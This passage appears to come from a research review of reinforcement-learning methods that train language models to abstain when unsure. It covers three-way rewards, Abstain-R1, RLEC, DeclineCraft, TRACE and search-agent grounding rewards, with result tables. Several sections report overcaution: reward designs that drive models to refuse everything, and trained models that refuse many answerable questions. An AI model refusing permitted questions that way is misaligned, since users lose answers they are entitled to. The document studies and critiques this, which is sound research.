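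Suppose a model attempts a question twice, answering wrongly once and abstaining once. Under the two-way reward, both attempts earn −1, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-way reward, abstaining earns 0, which is above the average of −0.5, so it becomes more likely. In a group of any size, the three-way reward favors abstaining when wrong answers outnumber right ones and discourages it when they are fewer. This matches the 50% confidence threshold for a penalty of 1 point.

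The table shows averages over four sets of questions, with retrieved documents in the context.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| with the two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| with the three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no extra training | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| with the two-way reward | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
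| with the three-way reward | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

The two-way reward produced the most right answers but almost eliminated abstention. The three-way reward reduced right answers by 8 to 10 percentage points and wrong answers by 29 to 36. If a right answer earns one point, the three-way reward therefore scores higher when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.3 points. The drop in right answers was larger on difficult questions. On Musique, Qwen got 22.8% right with the two-way reward and 8.4% with the three-way reward, under which it abstained on 83% of the questions.

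### How a reward can teach a model to refuse

If the penalty for errors is too high, a model can do best by abstaining on every question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and the model is right at most 80% of the time, even on its easiest questions. Answering then earns at most 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, while abstaining earns 0. Once the model abstains in every attempt in a group, all the rewards are equal and GRPO has nothing to reinforce, so the model may never start answering again.

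A reward can also cause needless refusals if it sometimes gives points for abstaining and never deducts them. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) had to avoid this in *Abstain-R1*, where they trained Qwen2.5-3B on both answerable and unanswerable problems. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, and correctly naming what is missing earns another 0.7. For example, one problem gives an equation for *x* and asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*, so the model should say that *y* is missing. On an answerable problem, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" loses 1.

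Without that last penalty, a model could score higher by refusing hard problems than by trying to solve them. Suppose it cannot tell whether a hard problem is answerable, and would solve it only 10% of the time if it were. About 30% of the training problems were unanswerable, so answering earns an average of 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.07 points. A bare "I don't know" earns an average of 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, without the penalty. With the penalty, that average falls to 0.09 − 0.7, or −0.61.

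The results followed this pattern. The table shows how the 3-billion-parameter model did on Liang and colleagues' test set.

| Version of the model | Right on answerable problems | Refused answerable problems | Refused unanswerable problems | Also named what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| No extra training, five worked examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
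| Trained without the penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Trained with the penalty (Abstain-R1) | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Trained without unanswerable problems | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

Abstain-R1's training raised the refusal rate on unanswerable problems from 9.4% to 68.1%, but most of that increase was possible without training. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised the rate to 59.2%. Including unanswerable problems in training also lowered accuracy on answerable ones, which a comparison with the original model does not show. The same model trained without any unanswerable problems got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, about 10 points more than Abstain-R1.

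Liang and colleagues trained the model on written examples of good refusals before RL. When they skipped that stage, the model still learned to refuse but named what was missing in only 8.5% of cases. The original model almost never named it, so RL had few successes to reinforce, as in the experiments with the key and the hammer.

Most of the test problems came from the same collections as the training data. On two collections not used in training, the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused rose from 30% to 40% on one and from 82% to 91% on the other.

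### Letting the user set the required confidence

The penalty in TruthRL is fixed, so a developer would have to retrain the model for users who need fewer errors. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to follow a confidence target *p* stated in the prompt. Their method, RLEC, starts from the penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A wrong answer loses *p*/(1 − *p*) points, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above *p*. An earlier method, ERT, used the same reward, but its model behaved almost identically at every target.

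He and colleagues trace that failure to a detail of GRPO. After subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, GRPO divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Consider a group with two abstentions and two wrong answers:

- At a target of 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point. The rewards are 0.5 above or below the average, and the standard deviation is 0.5.
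- At a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. The rewards are 4.5 above or below the average, and the standard deviation is 4.5.

After the division, every attempt is exactly 1 above or below average in both cases, so the larger penalty has no extra effect. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of the difference, and such groups were rare.

Because RLEC leaves out the division, the large penalties at high targets can dominate training. The method therefore gradually scales down both rewards and penalties at those targets. By the end of training, a right answer at a target of 0.9 earns 0.1 points and a wrong one loses 0.9. The ratio between the two is unchanged, so the model should still answer only when it is more than 90% confident.

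With RLEC, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Changing the target had little effect with ERT, TruthRL or ordinary RL, though only ERT among these was designed to respond to it. RLEC had little effect on accuracy when the model had to answer every question.

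But 81% is still below the 90% requested, and the method worked much worse on obscure facts. On SimpleQA, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with RLEC missed the requested accuracy by an average of 37 points, the same as one trained with ordinary RL. When the score counted abstentions, the RLEC model did better than the ordinary RL model, but worse than if it had never answered.

The training data consisted of math problems and questions that combine facts from Wikipedia, while the tests also covered science exams and other factual questions. On competition math, the model responded sensibly to targets up to 0.95, although the targets in training went no higher than 0.90. As the target rose, wrong answers disappeared much faster than right ones. The model therefore seems better at recognizing which math problems it can solve than which facts it doesn't know.

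### Whether abstention carries over to new questions

Before these RL methods, researchers often trained models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the answer. R-Tuning, for example, does this for training questions that the model gets wrong. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, trained Llama 3 8B with R-Tuning on one set of factual questions and tested it on others. The trained model refused many questions it could have answered, and its accuracy fell from 68% to 26% on trivia and from 65% to 15% on science exam questions.

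An and Xu's own method has the model give ten answers to each training question and say whether it is sure of each one. The model earns a reward for "sure" if at least five of the ten answers mean the same thing, and for "unsure" otherwise. A separate reward for right answers discourages it from confidently repeating one wrong answer. With "unsure" counted as an abstention, accuracy fell only to 62% on trivia and 52% on the science questions. But on Natural Questions it fell from 37% to 22%, so this method also withheld or lost many right answers.

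Joren and colleagues trained models on questions that came with documents, including some examples where the answer was "I don't know." The models often gave more right answers afterward, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning could probably improve both accuracy and abstention, but they had not found a reliable way to do it.

*DeclineCraft* (October 2026), an independent test, included Abstain-R1 and two models trained with Trust-Align, a method that teaches models to abstain when the documents do not state the answer. All three abstained correctly more often than the models they were built from, but attempted fewer answerable questions. For the 3-billion-parameter Trust-Align model, the rate of correct abstention rose from 36% to 89%, but accuracy fell from 49% to 23%, and the model attempted only 44% of the answerable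 questions. The paper concludes that training shifted the models toward abstaining without improving the tradeoff between answering and abstaining.

The test was somewhat unfair to these models. It accepted correct answers from memory, which Trust-Align teaches models not to give, and Abstain-R1's training had not included retrieved documents. Still, a company that adopted such a model would face similar mismatches between the training data and its users' questions.

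### Shorter reasoning

AbstentionBench showed that models trained to reason abstained less than the models they were built from. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) found more evidence for this in six pairs of models. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than the ordinary ones, relative to how well each answered complete questions. The reasoning versions usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then kept going.

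The researchers designed a reward that discourages long reasoning after a response first mentions missing information. A response starts with 0.5 points and gains another 0.5 for a right answer or a justified abstention. It then loses 0.5 times the share of its reasoning that comes after that first mention. A response that mentions the gap in its 10th sentence and justifiably abstains after 40 sentences scores 0.625. If it stops after 12, it scores about 0.92.

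Training with this reward raised abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%. Accuracy on complete questions fell by about 3 points, compared with 9 for a reward that only penalized length.

However, shorter reasoning may not have caused the improvement in abstention. A third reward, based only on whether the response was right, also improved abstention significantly but hardly shortened the reasoning on incomplete questions (from 1,261 to 1,170 tokens, or short pieces of text). Abstention probably improved mainly because all three rewards gave credit for justified abstentions and about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable.

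The result is therefore consistent with the finding that reasoning training harms abstention. As in Gu and colleagues' experiments, further RL that includes incomplete questions can reverse the harm. The efficiency reward mainly reduces computation. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The test questions were new but came from the same two benchmarks as the training questions, and the prompt warned that information might be missing.

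### Training on conflicts

Ordinary post-training can also make a model rely less on the documents in its context. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes a finding by Goyal and colleagues that instruction tuning, which trains models on example requests and responses, can have this effect. This happens because a model can answer many of the examples without the context, and those examples come to dominate the training.

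*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that Goyal and colleagues partly reversed the effect by training on passages that contradicted the model's memory. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three training collections depended on their context. Marking those examples during training improved performance on tasks that required the context. But a model that learns to favor every contradicting passage over its memory will also answer incorrectly when the passage is false.

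TRACE, a method from September 2026, trains a model to answer correctly whether the right answer is in its memory or in a passage it is given. In *Parameters vs. Context*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) first had the model answer each training question from memory. The model then answered with a passage and revised that answer in a debate with a stronger model. The researchers used the answer key to record whether the memory, the passage or both were right. They then trained the model to give the right answer and avoid the wrong ones that came up in the debate. The finished model answers alone, so the debate adds no computation when people use it.

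In one test, a passage falsely described Robert Evans, an American, as Belgian. The models had to name the native language of his country's head of government. A model trained with a competing method followed the passage and answered "Dutch". The TRACE model rejected the claim about his citizenship and answered "English".

The next table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the answer key on ConFiQA, a set of questions paired with altered passages. The first two columns of results cover questions that need only one fact.

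| Model | True passage | False passage | Contradictory passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no extra training | 74.4% | 11.3% | 59.5% |
| with TRACE | 86.9% | 37.5% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 76.4% | 24.9% | 61.2% |
| with TRACE | 91.9% | 44.9% | 92.6% |

Before TRACE training, Qwen correctly answered 32.3% of the questions in the false-passage column without any passage, and Llama answered 42.7%. After training, both models scored slightly higher than this even when given a false passage. TRACE seems to have removed most of the harm the passages did, but a model cannot recover a fact it never learned if its only passage is false. The results with contradictory passages are more impressive because that evidence also included the correct answer.

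Some of the improvement came from writing complete answers. Models sometimes wrote only "First" when the correct answer was "First Lady of the United States", so Huang and colleagues also trained them to give the full answer. In tests with Qwen, leaving out this training lowered the average score by 4.1 points, while leaving out the debate lowered it by 2.8 points.

TRACE was less useful when passages mixed relevant and irrelevant facts. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, both models did slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. All the passages came from the benchmarks, so the trial does not show how the method handles real search results. The training also left out questions that neither source could answer, so it does not teach a model to abstain.

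### Rewarding search agents for noticing disagreement

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, to find out what a reward for correct answers alone misses. All the answers had passed a check for correctness, but a third cited several pages that traced back to a single origin, and 12.5% failed to acknowledge a conflict between sources. Among the answers that passed the earlier checks and had conflicting sources, about 60% did not mention the conflict.

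The researchers trained small models to score answers on how they use their sources. A reward model makes up to six checks and stops at the first failure:

1. The main claim cites a relevant page.
2. At least two cited pages support it.
3. Those pages are independent.
4. The answer acknowledges any conflict between the sources.
5. If there is a conflict, the answer reports which source supports each side. If there is none, it doesn't overstate or understate the agreement.
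6. For conflicts, the answer gives more weight to authoritative, recent and consistent sources.

An answer's score is the number of the check it failed, or 7 if it passed every check that applied. Training a 4-billion-parameter model to assign these scores raised its share of exactly correct scores on 1,160 test cases from 38% to 84%. The researchers then used this model to reward an 8-billion-parameter agent. According to a separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent's average score on 512 questions rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

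Much of this gain came from better citations. The number of answers that failed the first check fell from 186 to 20. Among answers that reached the fourth check, the share that missed a conflict fell only from 39% (63 of 161) to 35% (110 of 316). These two groups of answers cover different questions, so they are not strictly comparable, but the trial gives little evidence that the agent learned to notice conflicts.

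The agent worked with a fixed set of pages and could not search again to settle a conflict. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was true, and the researchers do not claim that the agent answered more questions correctly. The data were mostly in Chinese and came from one service.

### Judgments without a formal answer

Most of these rewards rely on an answer key or a label marking a question as unanswerable. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, October 2026) tests whether training can also improve judgments that no program can verify, such as whether evidence supports a causal claim. Yin calls the experiment a "knock-in" study because it adds one kind of training to a model and compares the result with the original.

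Each flawed case contained an analysis with a statistical problem, such as a third factor that might explain both the supposed cause and the effect. The model was told to act on the analysis but was not asked whether it was sound, so it had to object unprompted. Training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's correct refusals from 25% to 100% of 40 flawed cases and reduced its needless refusals from 8.9% to 1.1% of 281 sound claims. A control model, trained on the same material with the answers shuffled, refused 91.1% of the sound claims, so the improvement depended on training with correct answers.

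The supervised stage, in which the model trained on example answers, reached 100% on its own, so the study does not show that the RL stage helped. Only five of the sound claims came from kinds of material not used in training. Yin also saw gains in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but all the models belonged to one family.

Language models rated the responses, and no human experts checked them independently. The results depended heavily on the rater. The automatic judge that supplied the training reward marked 56.2% of the shuffled model's responses to flawed cases as correct, compared with 5% in the blinded ratings.

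The phrase "no formal answer" also needs qualification, because every flawed case had a known defect and the training labels identified the right response. The study shows that a model can learn to apply such labels to similar claims. A harder test would use claims that nobody could label with confidence because experts disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient.
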